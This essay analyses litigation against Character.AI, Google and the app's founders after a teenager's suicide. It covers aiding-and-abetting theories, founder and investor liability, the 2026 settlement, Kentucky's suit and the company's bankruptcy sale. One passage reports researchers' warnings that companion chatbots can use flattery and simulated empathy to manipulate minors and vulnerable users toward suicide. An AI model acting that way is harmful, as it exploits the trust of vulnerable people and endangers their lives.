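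Matt Bergman, another of Garcia's lawyers, called it historic that Google could be liable for "supplying the digital infrastructure", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Conway's ruling was narrower than that description, because she relied on the alleged transfer of technology as well as the infrastructure. Read broadly, Bergman's description would make every cloud company a maker of components for its customers' products.

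### The claims about help and profit

A claim of aiding and abetting doesn't require identifying a component. Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. It isn't enough that Google should have known or that it ignored warning signs.

Google argued that its cloud service was routine business, like the services Twitter provided in *Taamneh*, where the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided terrorists by letting them use its platform. Conway disagreed because anyone could open a Twitter account, whereas Google's services, according to Garcia, were available only to sophisticated customers and tailored to Character.AI. The distinction is fair, and it makes the cloud partnership more useful to this claim than to the component claim, since help can be substantial without being part of the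 product.

Conway's treatment of knowledge is less convincing. She relied on internal Google reports about LaMDA's dangers, and compared them to a case in which Wells Fargo's investigators had examined a fraudster's accounts. But the bank's staff had looked at the fraudster's own transactions, while Google's researchers had studied Google's model before Character.AI existed. To infer actual knowledge from those reports, a jury would have to find that the start-up's model shared LaMDA's faults and that Google knew it did. According to Goldman's blog, Conway could not consider evidence of later fixes at this stage. If Google believed that it or the start-up had dealt with the problem, the inference could fail once a court looked at the evidence.

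Unjust enrichment is a claim to recover a benefit the defendant cannot fairly keep. Google replied that it had received nothing directly from Setzer, and Florida law requires a direct benefit. Conway agreed that a licence to models trained on users' data was too indirect. She let the claim proceed only because of the allegation that Google had access to the data itself, so the claim depended on the same unproven fact as Harris's remark. Even a win might have been worth little, since one teenager's subscription fees and data are a small part of a large business.

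Google also objected that five of the eight claims against it treated all the defendants as one entity. Conway found the complaint "not a model of clarity" but clear enough to answer. She later reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public", although it was Character Technologies that released it. Garcia herself dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

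### Google's defence

Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda said after the ruling that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate". He added that Google did not create, design or manage the app or any of its components, Brittain reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*. In court, Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, that the app contained none of its proprietary technology, and that Google was only an investor and service provider with no knowledge of any wrongdoing.

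The facts strongly support this defence. Google's staff raised concerns about LaMDA, and Google kept it from the public. Two employees then resigned, as they were entitled to do, and built a different product with outside money. Google did not decide who could sign up, how the characters behaved or how the app responded to a child who mentioned suicide. If a company's internal warnings about its own research can later make it liable for a former employee's product, companies have a reason to stop writing such warnings down.

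"Entirely separate" is still an overstatement. Google's own lawyers called it an investor, and it held a note that could have become shares. Google also offered the app in its Play store, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it did not distribute the app, though Garcia's main theories were not about the store. Separate ownership is a good answer to the claim that Google inherited Character Technologies' liabilities, but not to the charge that Google helped a company whose product it knew to be dangerous.

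### What Google knew, and when

The oldest evidence is Google employees' concern that LaMDA users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" because people naturally assume that someone is behind the words. The research paper that Carlton says both founders co-wrote at Google makes a similar point. She also mentions Blake Lemoine, a Google employee who came to believe that the technology was sentient. Together these show that Google understood the general danger of a chatbot that seems human, but they are little evidence about children or this app.

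Futurism's *On Deaf Ears* describes a later, far more specific paper by 20 current and former Google researchers, who warned that chatbots acting as friends or lovers could target minors and manipulate vulnerable users into suicide. They singled out flattery and simulated empathy as ways for a chatbot to win a user's trust. The paper came out in April 2024, two months after Setzer's death, so it is good evidence of what Google could have known when it signed the licensing deal that August, but much weaker evidence of what it knew while he was using the app.

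Google warned at the beginning of 2024 that it might remove Character.AI from the Play store over safety concerns, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a news digest. Conway's order doesn't mention this warning, but it may be the most important evidence. Unlike the LaMDA research, it would concern the app itself, and it may have come while Setzer was still alive. The Information separately reported that Character.AI employees were worried before the deal about its effect on children.

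The warning's value to a plaintiff depends on its wording and date. A January warning about self-harm or sexual conversations with minors would come close to proving that Google had actual knowledge while it was supplying the start-up's computing. A complaint about another breach of store policy would prove much less. Google could also argue that threatening to remove an app is the opposite of helping it. That argument would be stronger if Google had removed the app, but it was still in the Play store when Garcia amended her complaint in November 2024.

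## Whether founders and investors answer personally

Segall's reporting raises the question of who pays when the people who designed and funded a harmful app have taken their money and left. The question is now a practical one for Character.AI, because Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas returned to Google in August 2024 and the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. By then Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

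Garcia's suit named both founders, and so did one that a Texas mother described in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025).

### When a founder is liable

A corporation is legally separate from the people who own and run it, so they normally don't owe its debts. But a delivery driver who injures a pedestrian is liable even if he was working for a company at the time, and so is an officer who personally commits or orders a wrong. Lawyers call this personal participation. The plaintiff has to show what the officer did or decided, because a senior title isn't enough.

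A plaintiff can also ask the court to set aside the company's separate identity and treat its debts as the owner's. Courts rarely agree, and they usually require proof that the owner ran the company as an extension of himself, for example by mixing its money with his own, and used it to commit fraud or a similar injustice. A court is unlikely to do this with Character Technologies, which had outside investors, employees and paying customers.

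Kentucky argues both that Character.AI's two founders are liable for what they did personally and that they and the company are one enterprise. It sued the company and the founders, but not Google, on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot harm case from a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Shazeer, as chief executive, and De Freitas, as president, each personally coded a substantial part of the language model and directed the staff. The two paragraphs that treat the founders and the company as one enterprise are boilerplate, and neither describes any misuse of company money, so the case against the founders depends on their personal participation.

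Kentucky has to connect each man to particular decisions, such as launching without age checks or warnings, because coding a language model is not itself a wrong. As chief executive of a young start-up, Shazeer probably made or approved those decisions, and internal messages could prove it. The complaint is weaker on De Freitas. One passage about the court's power over him traces the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions", wording apparently copied from the passage about Shazeer.

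It also matters when the harm occurred. The founders ran the company from its launch in September 2022 until August 2024. Setzer died in that period, as did Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose parents have also sued. Kentucky makes allegations about conversations in 2025, when other people were running the app. A designer can be liable for a defect that remains after he leaves, but he can fairly reply that his successors had time to fix it.

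### Whether a court can reach them

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, or power over the particular defendant, which depends on the defendant's ties to the place where the court sits. Both founders live in California, while Garcia sued in Florida and Kentucky sued in its own courts.

A court's power over a company doesn't automatically extend to its officers. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an employee's ties to a state must be judged separately from the employer's, but that working for a company doesn't protect an employee from being sued there. The Court let a California actress sue a Florida reporter and his editor in California because they had aimed a story at her there. Florida also generally protects officers from being sued in its courts over acts outside the state done purely on a company's behalf, except for fraud and other intentional misconduct.

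Kentucky argues that the founders released the app nationwide knowing that Kentuckians would use it. That argument is strong against the company, which had registered to do business in Kentucky and sold subscriptions there. It is weaker against the founders, because it would let any state's courts try the executives behind any national product. The reporter in *Calder*, by contrast, knew whom he was writing about and where she lived. Kentucky would have a stronger case if it found something that Shazeer or De Freitas specifically aimed at the state.

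A court that dismisses the claims against a founder for lack of jurisdiction hasn't decided whether he did anything wrong, so the plaintiff can usually sue him again where he lives, if the deadline hasn't passed. Garcia's case settled before any court decided whether either founder was personally liable.

### What the founders said in public

Kentucky's best evidence of Shazeer's thinking is his own interviews. In April 2023 an interviewer asked why Google hadn't released LaMDA. He replied that large companies worry about products that "can say anything", and that it was a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain". He said a start-up could move faster, and he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". In an interview that January, he had compared the work to alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want".

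These remarks show that Shazeer knew the product was unpredictable and chose to move quickly anyway, but not that he expected it to endanger children. An unpredictable product might only insult people or get facts wrong. Kentucky claims he publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release", but nothing in the April exchange it quotes is that strong.

Kentucky also gets the order of events wrong in its complaint. It suggests that the founders left Google after the June 2022 controversy over Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, but they had left seven months earlier. The correct order still helps Kentucky, because the controversy came three months before Character.AI launched. Kentucky also alleges that both founders endorsed minimum safety objectives in a February 2022 paper on LaMDA, then launched before finishing the work needed to meet them.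 If internal records confirm this, they would help Kentucky more than the interviews.

The founders' best-known remark is that the product was meant to replace "your mom". Harris says they made it in an investor presentation, while Garcia says they made it on podcasts. It could be a tasteless joke if made on a podcast, but in an investor presentation it would be evidence that the business plan was to replace a close relationship and that the investors knew this when they invested. Garcia's account fits better with Shazeer's habit of talking loosely in interviews, and there isn't enough evidence to treat the remark as a pitch to investors unless the presentation turns up.

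### Why investors are harder to reach

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they don't owe the company's debts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in Character.AI in 2023 that valued it at $1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny. If Character.AI fails, the firm can lose its stake, but it doesn't have to pay injured users.

To sue an investor, a user needs a claim based on the investor's own conduct. Negligence law generally puts a duty on the person who creates a danger, and buying shares in a company is not the same as designing its app or setting the app's age rating. If funding alone created a duty, a pension fund would owe one to the customers of every company in its portfolio.

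Investors can lose this protection by doing more than investing. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company isn't liable for pollution at a subsidiary's factory merely because it controls the subsidiary, but can be if it runs the factory itself. By the same logic, a venture capitalist who ordered a start-up to drop its age checks could be liable for that decision. An investor who knowingly gave substantial help to a specific wrong could also be liable.

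Even Google was sued by Garcia over what it allegedly did and knew, not over its investment. Andreessen Horowitz was not a defendant in her suit, the Texas suit or Kentucky's. Shazeer's alchemy interview was public two months before Character.AI's billion-dollar valuation, so investors could have known how he felt about risk, but that is very different from knowing that the app was harming children. A plaintiff would need something like a safety report to the board, followed by a vote to continue.

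### Gains kept and harms left behind

Kentucky says that Shazeer was a majority shareholder and that De Freitas held equity, so both stood to gain, as did other shareholders, from whatever part of Google's reported $2.7 billion reached the owners. The staff who left with the founders got jobs at Google.

By December 2026, bids for the rest of the business totalled about a fiftieth of the reported value of the Google deal. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one bidder offered just over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets.

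The argument for protecting shareholders is that few people would fund a risky company if they could lose their homes in one lawsuit. Small investors can't supervise a product, and they need to know in advance how much they could lose. Founders can similarly argue that engineers who feared personal ruin might avoid any product that a child could misuse. Lawsuits were also not the only reason Character.AI failed. Bot Mutiny reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026 and had spent $56.1 million on computing in eight months.

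The argument against limited liability is that it works best for people who can bargain. A bank that lends to a start-up can charge more interest or demand a personal guarantee, but a 14-year-old who downloads an app can't negotiate similar protection. Owners also tend to receive the money from a sale before the injuries come to light, so they may profit from risks while other people bear the harm.

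This objection is much stronger against founders who designed the product than against investors who only funded it. The law already lets people sue those founders for what they personally did. Legislators could go further and make shareholders pay injury claims in proportion to their shares, though someone would then have to pursue every shareholder. Requiring makers of AI companions to carry liability insurance seems more practical. Insurance would leave money for injured users even if the company failed, and the insurer would have a reason to check the product's safety.

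### The settlement and Kentucky's suit

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and other families, including some from Colorado, Texas and New York. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability and that the terms are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether Shazeer or De Freitas paid anything. The settlement spared the families a hard trial over causation and free speech, but it left no public ruling on who was responsible.

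Kentucky sued on the day Nolan's article appeared. A private settlement doesn't bind a state that took no part in it, and Kentucky wants different remedies from those the families sought. It seeks a court order to stop the alleged practices, a $2,000 penalty for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and the return of money the defendants wrongly gained. The total penalty would depend on whether a court counted violations by user, by conversation or in some other way.

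The last demand could in principle cover the founders' own gains. But Kentucky bases it on subscription fees and data from Kentuckians, while the $2.7 billion came from Google. A court would have to decide how much of that money, if any, came from wronging people in Kentucky.

### What the bankruptcy changes

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

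The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims must submit them in the bankruptcy, where they rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy itself. If the company disputes an injury or death claim, an ordinary federal trial court hears it, because a bankruptcy judge can't. Insurance may cover some claims. The same rules apply to any part of the January settlement that the company still owed in October.

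The bankruptcy may leave little money to share out. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid for the app included $24.7 million in cash. Even if Disney pays entirely in cash, the two bids will raise about $45 million, which is less than the company's debts even before legal fees.

The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, people the app has already harmed generally claim against the sale money, not the new owner. An early draft of the sale rules would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, even for families who don't follow bankruptcy filings. The company dropped that clause, according to Rijo (2026) in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale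 rules*.

The winning bidder for the app is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. According to Constantin (2026), *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, its contract named no investors, but Character.AI later disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the company. The buyer would be responsible for what the app does under its ownership, but injured users could again face a company with few assets and an investor protected by limited liability. A court hearing on the sales is set for 7 and 8 December.

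Kentucky has an advantage over private plaintiffs because the halt on lawsuits exempts governments enforcing safety and consumer laws. It can keep seeking an order against the company and ask a court to set penalties, though it must collect them through the bankruptcy. But an order against the old company will do little once someone else owns the app. Other states tried and failed to agree on safety terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They have since asked for conditions that would bind the buyer and reserved the right to bring their own enforcement suits.

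Claims against the founders and Google can generally continue, because the halt protects only the bankrupt company. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan for Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, that would have shielded its owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. Shazeer and De Freitas therefore can't count on Character Technologies' bankruptcy to protect them. It may leave them more exposed, because companies often promise to pay their officers' legal costs and judgments, and a bankrupt company's promise is worth little unless insurance backs it.

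Creditors might also try to recover money the owners received in 2024. They would have to show that the company got too little in return and was insolvent or left with too little money to operate. Federal bankruptcy law covers payments made within two years before the filing, so a payment made on 2 August 2024, when the deal was announced, would fall outside that limit by about ten weeks. State laws usually allow four years. The owners could reply that the company survived for more than two years after the deal, or that any money they got came from Google and never belonged to the company. Disney's bid also covers "certain Company claims", which the company's announcement doesn't identify. Creditors should check that these don't include claims against the former owners.

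### Florida, OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI in 2026 and has investigated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Unlike Shazeer and De Freitas, Altman still runs his company, so a court order could change what he does next. An investigation can uncover the internal records that a case against a founder usually lacks, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing. To hold Altman personally liable, Florida would still have to connect him to particular decisions about ChatGPT. His position as chief executive and general remarks about the risks of AI would not be enough. OpenAI is still operating and can pay a judgment itself, so a ruling against Altman would matter mainly as a warning to other executives.
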